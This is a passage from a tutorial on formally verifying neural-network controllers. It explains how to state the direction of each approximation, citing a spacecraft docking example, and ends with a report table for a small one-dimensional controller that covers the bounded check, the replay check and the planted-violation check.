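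The direction of each approximation should also be stated separately, because a T that is too large in one place and too small in another gives no guarantee. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) is a good model. In it, a neural network steers one spacecraft towards another, and the permitted speed depends on the distance between them. Speed and distance both involve square roots, which the verifier cannot encode exactly, so Mandal and colleagues replace the speed with an upper bound and the distance with a lower bound. Both changes can only enlarge the set of unsafe states. With the 400 directions they use, the upper and lower bounds differ by only about 0.003%.

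They also replace the circular docking region, which has a radius of 0.5 metres, with a square inside it. This makes the goal harder to reach, so a proof for the square also holds for the circle. However, the equations of motion are a linear approximation, and the direction of such an approximation is "neither" unless T includes a proven margin for the error.

For the small system, a complete report fits in a short table:

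| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Controller | N(x) = 1 − ReLU(x − 1), encoded exactly |
| State space and initial condition | 0 ≤ x ≤ 4; x₁ = 0 |
| Transition relation | −0.5 ≤ x' − x − N(x) ≤ 0.5 |
| Direction of each approximation | None needed; the limits of ±0.5 hold by definition |
| Requirement, depth and result | x < 3; k = 3; UNSAT |
| Any run of three states | Found: 0, 1, 2 |
| Run that meets the premise | Does not apply; the requirement has no premise |
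| Reachable dead end | None; every state in the state space has a successor |
| Replay | T allows all three steps of the real run 0, 1, 2.5, 2 |
| Planted violation | Controller fixed at +1; the solver finds 0, 1.5, 3 |
| Network replaced by a free action from −2 to 1 | SAT, so the proof depends on the network |
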